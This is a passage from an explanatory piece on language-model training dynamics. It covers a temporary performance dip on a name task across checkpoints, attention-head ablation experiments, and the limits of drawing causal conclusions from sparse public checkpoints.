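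They chose the lowest checkpoint with one set of names and confirmed it with another. The dip also appeared in all nine further runs, which varied the seed, the data order or the initial weights, and the low averaged 27.7%. Because the public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at this point, the researchers also studied a separately trained model with checkpoints every 50 steps, and its low came at step 2,850. To look for a cause, they replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with averages from other prompts, which weakened the wrong preference. Separately, they changed only the name those heads read at its first mention. The heads' contribution shifted toward the substituted name, which suggests the heads were copying the name they read.

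These runs drew randomly ordered text from a constant mixture, so the dip can occur without a change in the data distribution. The schedule is harder to rule out as a cause, because the runs shared it and the dip comes near the end of the initial rise in the learning rate. Public checkpoints can also start too late to show a stage. Aoyama and colleagues note that the first checkpoint of OLMo, another open model family, comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed.

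From a single public run on a changing stream, a researcher can establish only that the weights changed between two checkpoints in a way that affects a certain kind of text, and whether this happened before or after a published change in the mixture. If the change clearly began before the new data arrived, the new data can't have started it. If it began afterwards, the cause is unknown until someone with the data and the optimizer state runs the old-data branch.
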